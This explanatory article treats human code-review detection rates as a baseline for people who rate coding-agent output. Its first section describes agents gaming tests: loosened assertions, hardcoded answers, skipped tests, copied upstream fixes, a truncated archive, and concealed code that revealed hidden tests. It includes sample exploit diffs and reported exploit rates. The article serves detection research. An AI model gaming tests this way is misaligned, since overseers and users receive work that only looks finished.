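# Defect-detection rates in human code review as a baseline for rating agent code

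## What code reviewers and raters of agent code are asked to catch

In code review, someone other than the author reads source code, usually before it goes into use, to find mistakes the author missed. Researchers have studied code review since the 1970s, and much of their work measures what share of the mistakes in a piece of code a reader reports. Raters now score or compare code written by coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. Part of a rater's job is to notice when an agent has made the tests pass without doing the task. Detection rates from ordinary code review are the nearest long-standing measurements of how well people might do this.

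The formal version of code review came first. IBM engineer Michael Fagan described it in 1976 in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development*. An inspection has fixed roles: a moderator (who runs it), the designer, the programmer and a tester. After an overview, each of them studies the material alone. Then they meet, one of them paraphrases the code aloud, and the group records errors without trying to fix them. The programmer fixes them afterwards, and the moderator checks that the fixes are complete.

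Most teams now review code less formally, usually without a meeting. A programmer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, on a platform such as GitHub, and automatic tests run on it. One or two colleagues open the diff, which lists the lines added, removed and changed. They comment on particular lines and either approve the change or ask for revisions. Their comments may be about naming or design as well as bugs.

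A rater of agent code works from much the same material: the task description, the diff and the test results. Some raters also receive the full record of the agent's actions, often called a trajectory. Three software engineers read whole trajectories for the dataset in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), where trajectories in the final set averaged about 26 utterances. They marked whether each trajectory contained an exploit, what type it was, and how hard it was to detect.

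A reviewer's approval lets one change into one product, whereas a rater's approval may also become a training signal. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained coding models on the reactions of senior engineers who used an assistant in their daily work. A language model sorted the engineers' replies into approval, rejection and neither. Excluding the opening task descriptions, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Under the sorting rules, accepting a result and moving straight on to the next request can count as implicit approval, so an engineer who overlooks an exploit and moves on could teach the model to repeat it.

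Verdicts also affect how capable a model appears to be. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In its intermediate submissions, for example, the model concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were scored as failures, beyond 270 hours when they were scored as successes, and 71 hours when they were excluded, with a confidence interval for the last figure of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust, but all three came from the same runs, and the treatment of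 cheating alone moved the estimate more than twentyfold.

### One task and three diffs

In an invented example, a user reports that a program's `median` function gives the wrong answer for lists of even length. It should return the mean of the two middle values, but it returns the second of them. One test fails because it expects 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10 and the function returns 3.

The honest fix repairs the calculation:

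```diff
 def median(values):
     s = sorted(values)
-    return s[len(s) // 2]
+    mid = len(s) // 2
+    if len(s) % 2 == 0:
+        return (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) / 2
+    return s[mid]
```

The test edit leaves the function alone and loosens the test, so that any answer within half a unit of 2.5 will pass:

```diff
 def test_even_length():
-    assert median([1, 2, 3, 10]) == 2.5
+    assert abs(median([1, 2, 3, 10]) - 2.5) <= 0.5
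```

The hardcoded output recognises the list from the test and returns the expected answer for it:

```diff
 def median(values):
     s = sorted(values)
+    if s == [1, 2, 3, 10]:
+        return 2.5
     return s[len(s) // 2]
```

All three diffs make the failing test pass. A held-out test, which the agent cannot see, would distinguish the honest fix from the other two. For the list 4, 8, the honest fix returns the correct answer, 6, but the function returns 8 after either of the other changes. The test edit and the hardcoded output are exploits, meaning changes that let an agent pass the checks without doing the task. A rater without a held-out test has to notice them by reading the diffs.

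### Four counts and four measures

Suppose that a rater reads 200 changes of this sort, and that 20 of them contain an exploit. The counts below are invented.

| | Exploit present | Sound change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Rater passes it | 8 | 171 | 179 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Recall is the share of exploits that the rater reports, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Studies of code review often call it the detection rate and compute it over defects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the rater flags, 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that contain an exploit, 12 of 21, or 57%. Prevalence is the share of all changes that contain one, 20 of 200, or 10%. For a given recall and false-alarm rate, precision falls as exploits become rarer.

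The cell with the 8 missed exploits causes trouble because nobody knows that number in daily work, where a missed exploit looks exactly like a sound change. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) had this problem with an automatic filter in *FrogNano*, a Microsoft Research report on a small coding agent. Their rules searched 2,499 trajectories for suspicious commands and edits and flagged 546. Language models judged those 546 and confirmed 31 as exploits or attempted exploits, so the filter's precision was 5.7%. Its recall is unknown because the judges saw only the trajectories that the rules had flagged.

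### What a diff can show

In 2026, the Qwen Team and Kim et al. each published a taxonomy of exploits and the traces that let a reader recognise them. The table lists exploits from both taxonomies that leave traces in the diff, and the last column applies them to the invented task.

| Exploit | Trace in the diff | In the `median` task |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened assertion | An existing test accepts more results than before, or loses a check | The tolerance of 0.5 |
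| Skip marker | An existing test carries a new mark that skips it or expects it to fail | A skip line above the even-length test |
| Changed fixture or golden file | Stored test data or stored expected output differs | A data file in which 2.5 has become 3 |
| Changed test settings | Configuration alters which tests run, or how | A setting that leaves out the `median` tests |
| Branch on a test input | A condition matches a sample input, file path or fixture name | The `if` line in the hardcoded output |
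| Stored answers | The code looks up expected results | A list of test inputs with their medians |

Kim and colleagues add the broad exception handler, which suppresses the reported error and leaves its cause in place.

Similar types can be hard to tell apart. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect exploits during code generation, an annotator classified 305 trajectories without seeing an automatic judge's labels and agreed with the judge on the exact category in 78.5% of cases. Most disagreements were between hardcoding and special-casing, or between bypassing the evaluation and tampering with the tests. These disagreements matter little for a rater who only has to flag the change, but they do matter for anyone comparing recall between types across studies.

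Some exploits don't fit any row in the table. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a patch for a task in which compressed data had to be smaller than a baseline. The agent cut bytes off the end of the compressed stream until it was small enough. The archive was no longer readable, but the official test checked only its length. The agent had not edited a test or stored an answer, so a rater would have to understand what the patch's code does to catch the exploit.

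### What a diff may leave out

Even the honest fix to `median` could have come from an exploit. Many benchmark tasks come from public projects whose maintainers fixed the bug long ago, and an agent may download their fix. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) sorts such behaviour by where the solution came from: upstream code or discussions fetched over the network, later commits left in the local version history, code the model remembers from training, and other sources such as package caches. The submitted code may be correct and well written in every case. Evidence of a download is in the record of the agent's commands. In one trajectory that the Qwen Team reproduces, the agent identifies the pull request that fixed the issue and requests its diff by number. Code recalled from training may leave no trace unless the agent mentions the source in its reasoning.

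A rater who sees only the source files after grading will also miss any edits the agent made to test files. In the set-up that Kim and colleagues used, the grading program replaces any test file covered by the hidden tests with its own version, so an agent's edits to that file cannot raise the score. Edits to other test files survive and may hide something that the agent broke.

### Judging the act or the outcome

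An agent might submit the honest fix to `median` but also loosen the test. This change could belong in the left or the right column of the four-cell table, depending on what the rater is judging.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) counted a run as reward hacking, the usual name for exploits against a score, if the agent hardcoded an answer or modified the test files, even if its solution later proved correct. Gomez registered this rule before the analysis. Across the four conditions of the main experiment, there were 95 test edits, and in 70 runs an agent edited a test file and still submitted a correct solution. A rule based only on the submitted code would have left out most of the test edits. Each of the nine programming problems had a faulty checker or faulty test data, so an agent with valid code could fail and had a motive to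 change the test.

Yao and colleagues judged solutions by outcome. For each solution that had passed its benchmark's tests, a language model compared the patch with the task description and wrote a new test for any requirement the patch seemed to violate. They kept the test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second model then checked that the task asked for the behaviour being tested. For `median`, the held-out list 4, 8 would serve as such a test. Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing solutions by frontier models on five benchmarks. That figure includes ordinary oversights, such as a patch that assigns values to a list correctly except when the list is assigned to itself, so it is not the frequency of exploits. A rater who judges outcomes does not have to tell exploits from oversights, but cannot object to a copied fix that works.

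Judging acts takes less work, since the evidence for a test edit may be a single line and nobody has to run anything. It also protects the test file, which will keep checking other people's changes after the task ends. However, it produces false alarms, because honest programmers often edit tests. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that replaced a test expecting an error with one expecting an infinite value. The agent was right to do this, because the reference fix had removed that error and the old test was out of date. The criterion in their rubric is therefore whether the new test accepts behaviour that the correct fix would reject. Even so, about five of their verdicts on weakened tests were borderline cases, where an agent had written an equally strict test for a solution that happened to be wrong. The rubric also records separately whether an exploit was present and whether it could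 have changed the score, so readers can recover either count.

Agents often discuss exploits that they do not carry out, so raters with the full record must also decide whether to flag the discussion. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong. They found that in some passages labelled as hacking, the model only considered a hack, and sometimes then rejected it. They reserve "hack edit" for an action that writes the exploit into the code. Flagging a hack that the agent only considered would raise the false-alarm rate on runs that ended without an exploit.

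### How often agents do it

Gomez's baseline gives the most direct count of the two exploits in the invented task. Its agents had neither a policy against hacking nor a tool for reporting faults. Eight frontier models attempted each of the nine problems five times, and 85 of the 360 runs (23.6%) contained an exploit, 50 of them hardcoded outputs and 35 test edits. The study's design raises this figure. Gomez had excluded six other models because their exploit rates were below 8% in a screening round, and the rate was close to zero on nine control problems with sound checkers.

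The Qwen Team reviewed runs of an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on training tasks built from real pull requests. An automatic review found code fitted to the visible tests in 30.00% of runs and tampering with tests or expected outputs in 3.69%. Neither behaviour was associated with success. The model solved 59.99% of tasks overall but only 47.29% in runs with tampered tests, perhaps because agents tamper when they are stuck. Agents retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.32% of runs, and 72.34% of those runs passed. Retrieval was the exploit most closely associated with passing in this setting, and the final diff may not reveal it.

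Ludwig and colleagues found that such retrieval was far more common. They gave three open-weight models network access and a standard prompt on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repair tasks in nine programming languages. In 60.7% to 90.1% of runs, the model tried at least once to obtain the solution from elsewhere. Telling the models to work independently lowered the range to 9.8% to 14.2%. The counts come from a majority vote of three language models. Human annotators agreed with that vote on 87.8% of attempts in a sample from one of the agents.

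Published exploit rates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from Python projects, are hard to reconcile. Kim and colleagues put their agent's rate of attempted exploits at 2.5% in one place and 3.07% in another, while the 31 confirmed cases in their appendix make 1.2%. Weakening tests was the most common kind of attempt. The main text reports that no attempt could have changed a score, although the appendix labels one case effective. On the same benchmark, the Qwen Team found that its monitor flagged 51.49% of Qwen-Turbo's runs when the model had trained without monitoring, and 2.13% after monitored training. That monitor looks for suspicious access to information, such as a search for the original pull request, whereas the rubric in *FrogNano* excludes much innocent searching. A rater's queue could therefore contain one exploit in forty changes or one in two, and some of that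 difference comes from how exploits are counted.

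## Experiments that count how many known defects one reader finds

Nobody can count the defects that everyday reviews miss, so experimenters measure recall on programs with known defects. Some are seeded defects, which the experimenters planted, and others are the original programmer's mistakes, which were recorded when discovered. Each participant reads the code alone and reports every defect they notice. The experimenters then check the reports against the list of known defects.

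Most experiments of this kind compared reading with testing, so their participants also looked for faults by running programs. Their results differed on which method works better, but much less on how many faults a reader finds.

### Three methods and 34 faults

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version 1987) describes an experiment with 74 people. The first two rounds used 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland, most of whom had two years of professional experience or less. The third used 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation who developed ground-support software for satellites and had ten years of experience on average.

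The four short programs were a 169-line text formatter with 9 faults, a 145-line plotting routine with 6 faults, a 147-line set of list operations with 7 faults, and a 365-line program with 12 faults that maintained a database of references. The faults in the list operations and the database program were all made during original development, while the other two programs had a mixture of original and seeded faults. None of the code had comments, which Basili and Selby considered the worst case for a reader.

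Each participant worked on three programs, using a different method on each. Code readers received the specification and the source code but could not run the program. They used stepwise abstraction, in which the reader works out what each small block of code does, combines these descriptions until they cover the whole program, and compares the result with the specification. Functional testers saw only the specification, chose inputs from it and ran the program. Structural testers saw the code and chose inputs until every statement had run. Only then did they receive the specification and look for wrong outputs. Everyone in a round worked on the same program on the same day, so nobody could tell the others about its faults in advance.

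Across all three rounds, code readers found an average of 54.1% of the faults in a program, functional testers about 55% and structural testers 41.2%. The professionals found the most faults by reading, 16.0 percentage points above their average for the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 22.1 points). They averaged 49.8% over all methods, so they found about 60% by reading, which implies about 49% for the students who read code. In the first student group, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse, while the second group showed no difference between the methods.

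Individual results varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation for reading was 29 percentage points, so a reader who found only a quarter of the faults was not unusual. Across all methods, the share of a program's faults that one person found ranged from none to all.

The choice of program explains part of this variation. Across all three methods, the professionals found an average of 75% of the faults in the list operations, 47% in the formatter and 28% in the database program. The database program was more than twice as long as either of the others, but length is not the only difference. Four of the seven faults in the list operations look like the same misunderstanding repeated. Three operations mishandle a list with a single element, and another reports every list as one element shorter than it is. A person who understood one of these faults could probably find the rest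 quickly.

### Recall depends on the mix of faults

Basili and Selby also sorted the 34 faults into six types. The table gives the average share that participants found with each method.

| Type and number of faults | Example | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (8) | Wrong arithmetic operator | 70.9% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Initialisation (2) | Wrong starting value | 64.6% | 75.0% | 46.2% |
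| Interface (13) | Wrong argument passed to a procedure | 46.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Control (7) | Wrong condition in an `if` statement | 42.8% | 66.7% | 48.8% |
| Data (3) | Wrong index for the last element of an array | 20.7% | 28.3% | 26.8% |
| Cosmetic (1) | Misspelt error message | 16.7% | 8.3% | 7.7% |

Readers found more interface faults than either group of testers, and functional testers found more control faults than the other two groups. Readers found 56% of the faults caused by missing code and 54% of those caused by wrong code. Their specification described what should be there, which may have helped them notice missing code even though there was no faulty line to see. The only cosmetic fault was an error message that read "word to long". Five readers in six did not report it, perhaps because they were checking what the program computed and paid little attention to its wording.

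Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, uses a concept that makes the dependence on fault type explicit. The difficulty of a fault, written θ, is the probability that a given method misses it. For a program with n faults, the expected recall is:

recall = 1 − (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

In the table's reading column, the difficulty is 29.1% for a computation fault and 79.3% for a data fault. If a program had equal numbers of each, the average difficulty would be 54.2%, and readers would find 45.8% of the faults. The same readers would find 70.9% of the faults in a program with only computation faults. Recall therefore depends on the faults as well as the readers' skill, and it can change considerably when only the faults change.

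The fault types are a weak basis for prediction. Three of the six rows in the table cover three faults or fewer, and Basili and Selby acknowledge that another analyst could have classified the faults differently. For example, the bug in the earlier `median` function could be a computation fault, because the function returns a wrong value, or a control fault, because it lacks a branch for lists of even length.

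A larger set of experiments gives more reason to doubt the classification. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) placed faults of the same types in three programs and repeated the experiment at several universities. Faults of the same type often behaved differently in different programs, and some that were very easy to find in one run were not easy to find in another. The researchers concluded that the classification did not separate easy faults from hard ones.

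### What readers thought they had found

At the end of each session, the professionals estimated what percentage of the faults they had found. Their estimates averaged 75%, but they had found an average of 50%. The correlation between estimated and actual percentages was 0.79 for code readers and 0.57 for structural testers. Basili and Selby found no correlation for functional testers.

Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, reports that the readers thought they had found about half the faults and were right. They were therefore not all overestimating by the same amount, which a high correlation alone could not rule out. The functional testers thought they had found nearly all the faults. After the experiment, over 90% of the participants thought functional testing had worked best, although the professionals had found more faults by reading.

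The testers may have been overconfident because some faults never showed up in the output, so a run with few failures could look like evidence of a good program. A reader who cannot follow part of the code knows which part it was. In the two rounds where Basili and Selby measured how many faults showed up as visibly wrong output, the testers' inputs exposed 68.0% of them, and the testers failed to report about 30% of those.

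### Why the experiments rank reading differently

Two experiments from the 1970s were less favourable to reading. According to Basili and Selby's summary, Hetzel compared functional testing, code reading and a mixture of methods, and found that reading did worst. Myers compared functional testing, three-person reviews and a control group, and found no difference in effectiveness, although the reviews were less cost-effective. Because the reviewers worked together, Myers's result gives no recall figure for a single reader. Differences between the programs can't fully explain why Basili and Selby got different results, because they took their database program from Hetzel's thesis and most of their formatter's faults from Myers's article.

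Basili suggests that the difference lay in how people read. Participants in the earlier experiments read the code however they liked, while those at Maryland and NASA had to use stepwise abstraction. This may explain part of the difference, but later experiments in which participants learned the same technique still had mixed results.

*Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques*, by Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues, compares several of these later experiments. Kamsties and Lott ran theirs in 1995 with 50 students and three C programs. They also asked the testers to locate the faulty code after seeing a failure, which readers do anyway. They concluded that the three methods could be equally effective when people had little experience and enough time. In 1997, Macdonald and Miller gave 43 students a checklist and two C++ programs with 12 faults each.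 The students inspected one program on paper and the other with a software tool, first alone and then in groups. The medium made no great difference. Nobody tested the programs, so the experiment cannot compare reading with testing.

Juristo and Vegas then ran two experiments in Madrid. The larger one had 196 students and used four programs with nine faults each. The number of students who found a fault depended on the program, the method and the fault. In the other experiment, with 46 students, reading did worse than both kinds of testing for every type of fault.

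Juristo and colleagues extended this work to eight runs at four universities, and six of the runs included reading. Five of these took place in Madrid, each with 29 to 42 students who worked alone without a time limit. The sixth was in Seville, where 172 students worked in pairs. The programs had 146 to 209 lines and seven faults each. For each fault, the researchers computed the percentage of participants who found it. The average of these percentages equals the average recall when everyone reads the same program. This average was 47.23% for reading, compared with 79.26% and 78.43% for two kinds of testing similar to the functional and structural testing in the earlier study.

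Most of that gap could come from the scoring. Juristo and colleagues credited testers with a fault if they had written a test case that could expose it, whether or not they noticed the failure. Readers received credit only for faults they reported. Scoring the NASA professionals' tests the same way would also erase reading's 16-point lead, because their test inputs exposed 62.1% of the faults, slightly more than the roughly 60% they reported when reading.

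Both studies used the same scoring rule for readers. Students reported about 49% of the faults in the Maryland rounds and 47% in the Spanish runs roughly twenty years later. This agreement is more useful for rating agent code than the ranking is, because a rater who reads a diff has to notice and report the problem.

The Spanish average combines very different results from different programs. Readers did only slightly worse than testers on a program that handled tree structures, and much worse on the other two. One of those two, a symbol table, was similar to the tree program in many ways. Juristo and colleagues suspected that the faults in the tree program were easier, but they could not identify why.

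### Published averages

Wagner reviewed 68 papers on testing, inspection and automatic analysis. The published effectiveness of inspections ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%, with a mean of 34.14% and a median of 30%. These averages are well below those in the experiments above, but they cover requirements and design documents as well as code, and inspections with team meetings as well as individual reading. Wagner also weighted each published value equally, whether it came from a single experiment or was itself an average, because many papers did not report their sample sizes. The median is therefore a poor estimate for one person reading code, but it does show that a recall of 50% is high among published results for inspection.

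A newer synthesis by Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo (2017) combines results on the number of defects found per hour, which can't replace recall, the share of known defects found. A person who finds three obvious defects in half an hour and stops has a high hourly rate, even if the program contains twenty.

A NASA project offers a rough check from outside the laboratory. Two developers read all the code in a 40,000-line system, and according to Basili, only 26% of the faults were found by both. If two readers work independently and each has a recall of r, they will both find r² of all the faults, so an overlap of 26% implies a recall of 51%. The percentage may instead refer to the faults that at least one of them found, in which case the overlap is r / (2 − r) and the implied recall is 41%. Both values are likely to be too high, because faults that are easier for everyone increase the overlap,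 but they are not far from the results of the experiments.

### Which kinds of expertise matter

Of the experiments that Vallespir and colleagues compare, only the one at Maryland and NASA measured the participants' experience. Basili and Selby divided the professionals into eight advanced, eleven intermediate and thirteen junior participants, based on their years of work, degrees and managers' suggestions. The groups averaged 15.0, 10.9 and about 6 years of experience, but some junior participants had worked longer than some advanced ones.

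The three programs in the professional round contained 28 faults. On average, an advanced participant found 15 of them over the three sessions, an intermediate participant 12.5 and a junior participant 11.7. These totals combine reading with testing. When Basili and Selby compared the percentage of faults found instead of the count, the advanced group did better than the junior group but not measurably better than the intermediate one. They found no difference in recall between intermediate and junior participants in any round.

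Years of work alone poorly predicted the number of faults found, with a correlation of 0.22, or about 5% of the variation. They correlated more strongly with the number found per hour, at 0.41 across all 74 people, so experience might save time more than it prevents misses. But the 0.41 correlation mixes students with professionals, who worked in different programming languages and partly on different programs. Within the professional round, the expertise groups found faults at similar speeds.

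The managers' opinions may explain why the advanced group did better than years of work would predict. A manager can consider how well someone understands code, which years of work don't measure. This explanation is a guess, because the advanced group had only eight participants.

None of these experiments measured familiarity with the code, which is another kind of expertise. Basili and Selby made sure that no participant received their own program. The participants were therefore in the position of an annotator who opens an unfamiliar project, and their recall may be a poor guide to that of a maintainer who has worked on a project for years.

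Knowing a particular type of fault matters most obviously in security, where a reader has to recognise code that works correctly in normal use but that an attacker can exploit. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) asked developers to find known vulnerabilities in Anchor CMS, a web application. According to a literature summary on HackerNoon, studies of security review agree that developers can recognise some vulnerabilities, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. The summary describes such reviews as relatively ineffective overall.

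The share of known vulnerabilities that reviewers find may understate what they contribute to security. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) points out that research has often neglected coding weaknesses, which can lead to vulnerabilities later and are easier to see during review. A reviewer who objects to a missing input check could prevent an attack without identifying it.

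None of the comparisons of reading and testing separated readers who knew a fault type from readers who did not. Macdonald and Miller's checklist might have supplied some of this knowledge, but all their participants had one. The evidence on training is also indirect. Juristo and colleagues thought that short tutorials and low motivation might have reduced effectiveness at two of their sites, and that working in pairs might have made up for this in Seville. These conditions changed together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

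### From small faulty programs to a rater's queue

In the experiments that report a percentage for code reading, average recall ranges from 47% for students to about 60% for professionals. The conditions were favourable in several ways. The programs were 145 to 365 lines long, short enough to read in a single session. The professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on a program, or about 80 lines an hour. There was no significant difference in time between reading and testing. The professionals also had a specification that covered details such as what should happen when someone deletes an element from an empty list.

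Reading was also the participants' only way to find faults in the program they read. When NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory later made reading part of its normal development process, Basili and his colleagues were surprised to see very little reduction in defects. They suspected that developers read less carefully because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. A further experiment supported this suspicion, because developers who could not test afterwards read more effectively than those who knew they could. A rater who has already seen an agent's change pass its tests might also read less carefully, although this experiment did not involve agent code.

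The participants also knew there were defects to find. Every program in Basili and Selby's study contained at least six faults, so a reader who had found none had good reason to keep looking. A rater of agent code, by contrast, may have to read dozens of sound changes before reaching one with an exploit.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Basili and Selby list the number and percentage of faults detected among their measures, but not the number of correct passages that participants reported as faulty. A reader who reported every line as faulty would have scored 100%. Macdonald and Miller counted false reports for both individuals and groups, but all their programs contained faults too, so their counts could not give a false-alarm rate for changes without faults.

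## Experiments that vary the size, complexity, order and instructions of a review

Participants in the experiments with small faulty programs knew that there were faults to find, whereas someone reviewing a pull request usually doesn't. What reviewers find may also depend on the size of the change, the order of its files, or a colleague's request to check one thing in particular. More recent experiments vary these conditions one at a time. Researchers plant defects in a change, randomly assign reviewers to different versions of the task, and compare recall between the groups. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had much better reviewers, so a large difference in recall probably comes from the condition the researchers varied.

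### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a 160-line Java change that handles registration for a web service. Most participants were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The change contained two planted vulnerabilities. If a database query failed, the code wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The code also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

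All participants were told to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, which is roughly what a rater knows after an agent's run has succeeded. One group received no further instructions. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups read the same text and also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the change, and the other had seven, all relevant.

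| Group | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm | Share of all vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 12% |
| Security instruction (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 54% |
| Instruction and long checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 51% |
| Instruction and short checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 57% |

A few sentences of instruction raised recall from 12% to 54%. Reviewers sometimes stop looking after they find one problem, which could have lowered recall in the uninstructed group. To check whether this explained the difference, Braz and colleagues counted everyone who had found one vulnerability as having found both, and the instruction still had a significant effect.

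The reported eightfold increase in the likelihood of finding a vulnerability is a ratio of odds. Eight of the 33 uninstructed reviewers (24%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 84 of the 117 instructed reviewers (72%). The odds were 8 to 25 for the uninstructed group and 84 to 33 for the instructed group, about eight times as high, but the probability only tripled. Multiplying the uninstructed group's recall by eight would predict that instructed reviewers found 97% of the vulnerabilities, when they actually found about half.

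The participants' explanations suggest that the instruction directed their attention to security but didn't supply knowledge they lacked. Among uninstructed reviewers who missed the logged password, nine said they had concentrated on something other than security, six had overlooked the code and four lacked the knowledge. Only one uninstructed reviewer found the password, and that person worked at a bank that warned its staff about such logs. Lack of knowledge was the most common reason for missing the weak algorithm, MD5, with ten mentions, and it was still the most common reason among reviewers who had received the instruction.

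Other evidence supports the explanation based on attention. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) reports a survey of 182 practitioners about the issues they look for. Only nine mentioned security, but once the questionnaire brought it up, 111 said that they always considered it. Instructions also matter when people write code. Naiakshina and colleagues, whose work Braz and colleagues summarise, gave 40 students a programming task that involved storing passwords. Half received an ordinary task description, and none of them stored the passwords securely. The other half were told to produce a secure solution, and 12 of them achieved some level of security.

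### A warning that something is there

In an earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues went further and warned every participant that the code they had just reviewed was vulnerable. They recruited 146 people, of whom 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The participants reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays, and each was randomly assigned a version with one of two vulnerabilities. One version inserted an employee's ID directly into a database query, so an attacker could enter query language instead of an ID. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in many textbooks. The other version accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, and a user could profit from it.

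Both vulnerabilities came from a missing input check, and reviewers could have found either one from the visible code, but they detected the textbook attack much more readily. Because the comparison was randomised, it is good evidence that a familiar pattern helps. For the same reason, a rater might notice an `if` statement that contains a test's exact input, yet overlook a less recognisable way of fitting code to the tests.

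After the first review, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. Participants who thought they had missed it could review the code again. Many of them then found it, but 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never did. No comparison group reviewed the code a second time without the warning, so some of the improvement may have come from reading it twice.

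Because of the warning, participants also knew that there was something to find, an advantage they shared with the readers of the small faulty programs. The instruction in the 2022 experiment revealed less, although some participants may have guessed that the researchers had planted something.

A rater who only has to decide whether an agent's change is good is like the reviewers who were given no security instruction. Such a rater may spend their time on the design of the new function and treat a loosened assertion as routine maintenance. If the task is to check whether any test now accepts more results than before, the rater knows which files to open and what to compare. Most programmers know enough to answer that question, so inattention is probably a greater obstacle than ignorance, as it was for the logged password. Hardcoded outputs may be harder to catch, because a rater told to look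 for them still has to recognise which condition or stored value came from a test.

This is an inference from results on vulnerabilities, and the experiments provide little evidence about false alarms. The results table in *Less is More* counts found and missed vulnerabilities but not mistaken reports, and every participant reviewed a change that contained both vulnerabilities. Reviewers looking for security problems may also have objected to more safe code.

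### Checklists

The checklists in the 2022 experiment did not significantly improve detection over the instruction alone. The short checklist was close to a best case, because Braz and colleagues chose its questions to suit the change and included questions about the two vulnerabilities. More than half of the people who used it still missed the logged password.

Some participants explained how this could happen. A few read the checklist after finishing their review or ignored it. Others read it but lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. One person who missed the weak algorithm had thought MD5 was a good choice. Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 found it helpful, some because it made them look again at code they had passed over.

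These results don't rule out a benefit from checklists. For the weak algorithm, recall was 7 percentage points higher with the short checklist than with the instruction alone (95% interval −13 to +27 points). Braz and colleagues review earlier checklist experiments, which had mixed results. Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist reported more issues and half as many false positives as those who read however they liked. Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference in efficiency between the two methods, and two studies of requirements documents found no significant difference in the number of defects detected.

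A rater's checklist could be more useful if it asked for evidence. A rater may answer "Are the tests sound?" with a quick yes, but one who has to list every changed assertion must at least find them. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of question.

### The position of the faulty file

Review platforms such as GitHub list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this order affects recall. The 106 participants reviewed a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each, two of which contained a bug. One group saw one buggy file at the top of the list and the other at the bottom, and a second group saw the two swapped. The researchers renamed the files so the order still looked alphabetical, and they did not mention the bugs beforehand.

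One bug was in the condition for a discount. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should receive 10% off, but the code only covered levels above 2. The other was a missing `break` statement in code that calculated shipping costs by country, so after calculating the cost for the United Kingdom, the program continued into the default case and doubled it.

Reviewers found the discount bug in 34 of 56 cases (61%) when its file came first and in 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last (p = 0.011). They found the missing `break` in 26 of 50 cases (52%) when its file came first and in 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the discount bug took more effort to find because reviewers had to compare the documentation with the code. The missing `break` is a recognisable pattern, and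 one participant who found it said they always check for `break` because they had forgotten it in their own code.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that position matters for only one of the bugs. Recall was lower in the last file for both. The 95% interval for the missing `break` extends to a loss of 27 points, slightly more than the loss measured for the discount bug. For the two bugs combined, recall was 57% in the first file and 40% in the last.

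The time measurements fit this pattern, with the first file visible on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. Participants may have grown tired or decided that they had done enough. About three quarters of them denied that the position of either bug had influenced whether they found it.

File order matters for agent code because test files tend to come last in an alphabetical list, as Fregnan and colleagues note. A reviewer who works from top to bottom may therefore be paying less attention by the time they reach a test edit. The change in the experiment had only about 250 lines. The researchers expected a stronger effect in longer changes but did not test this.

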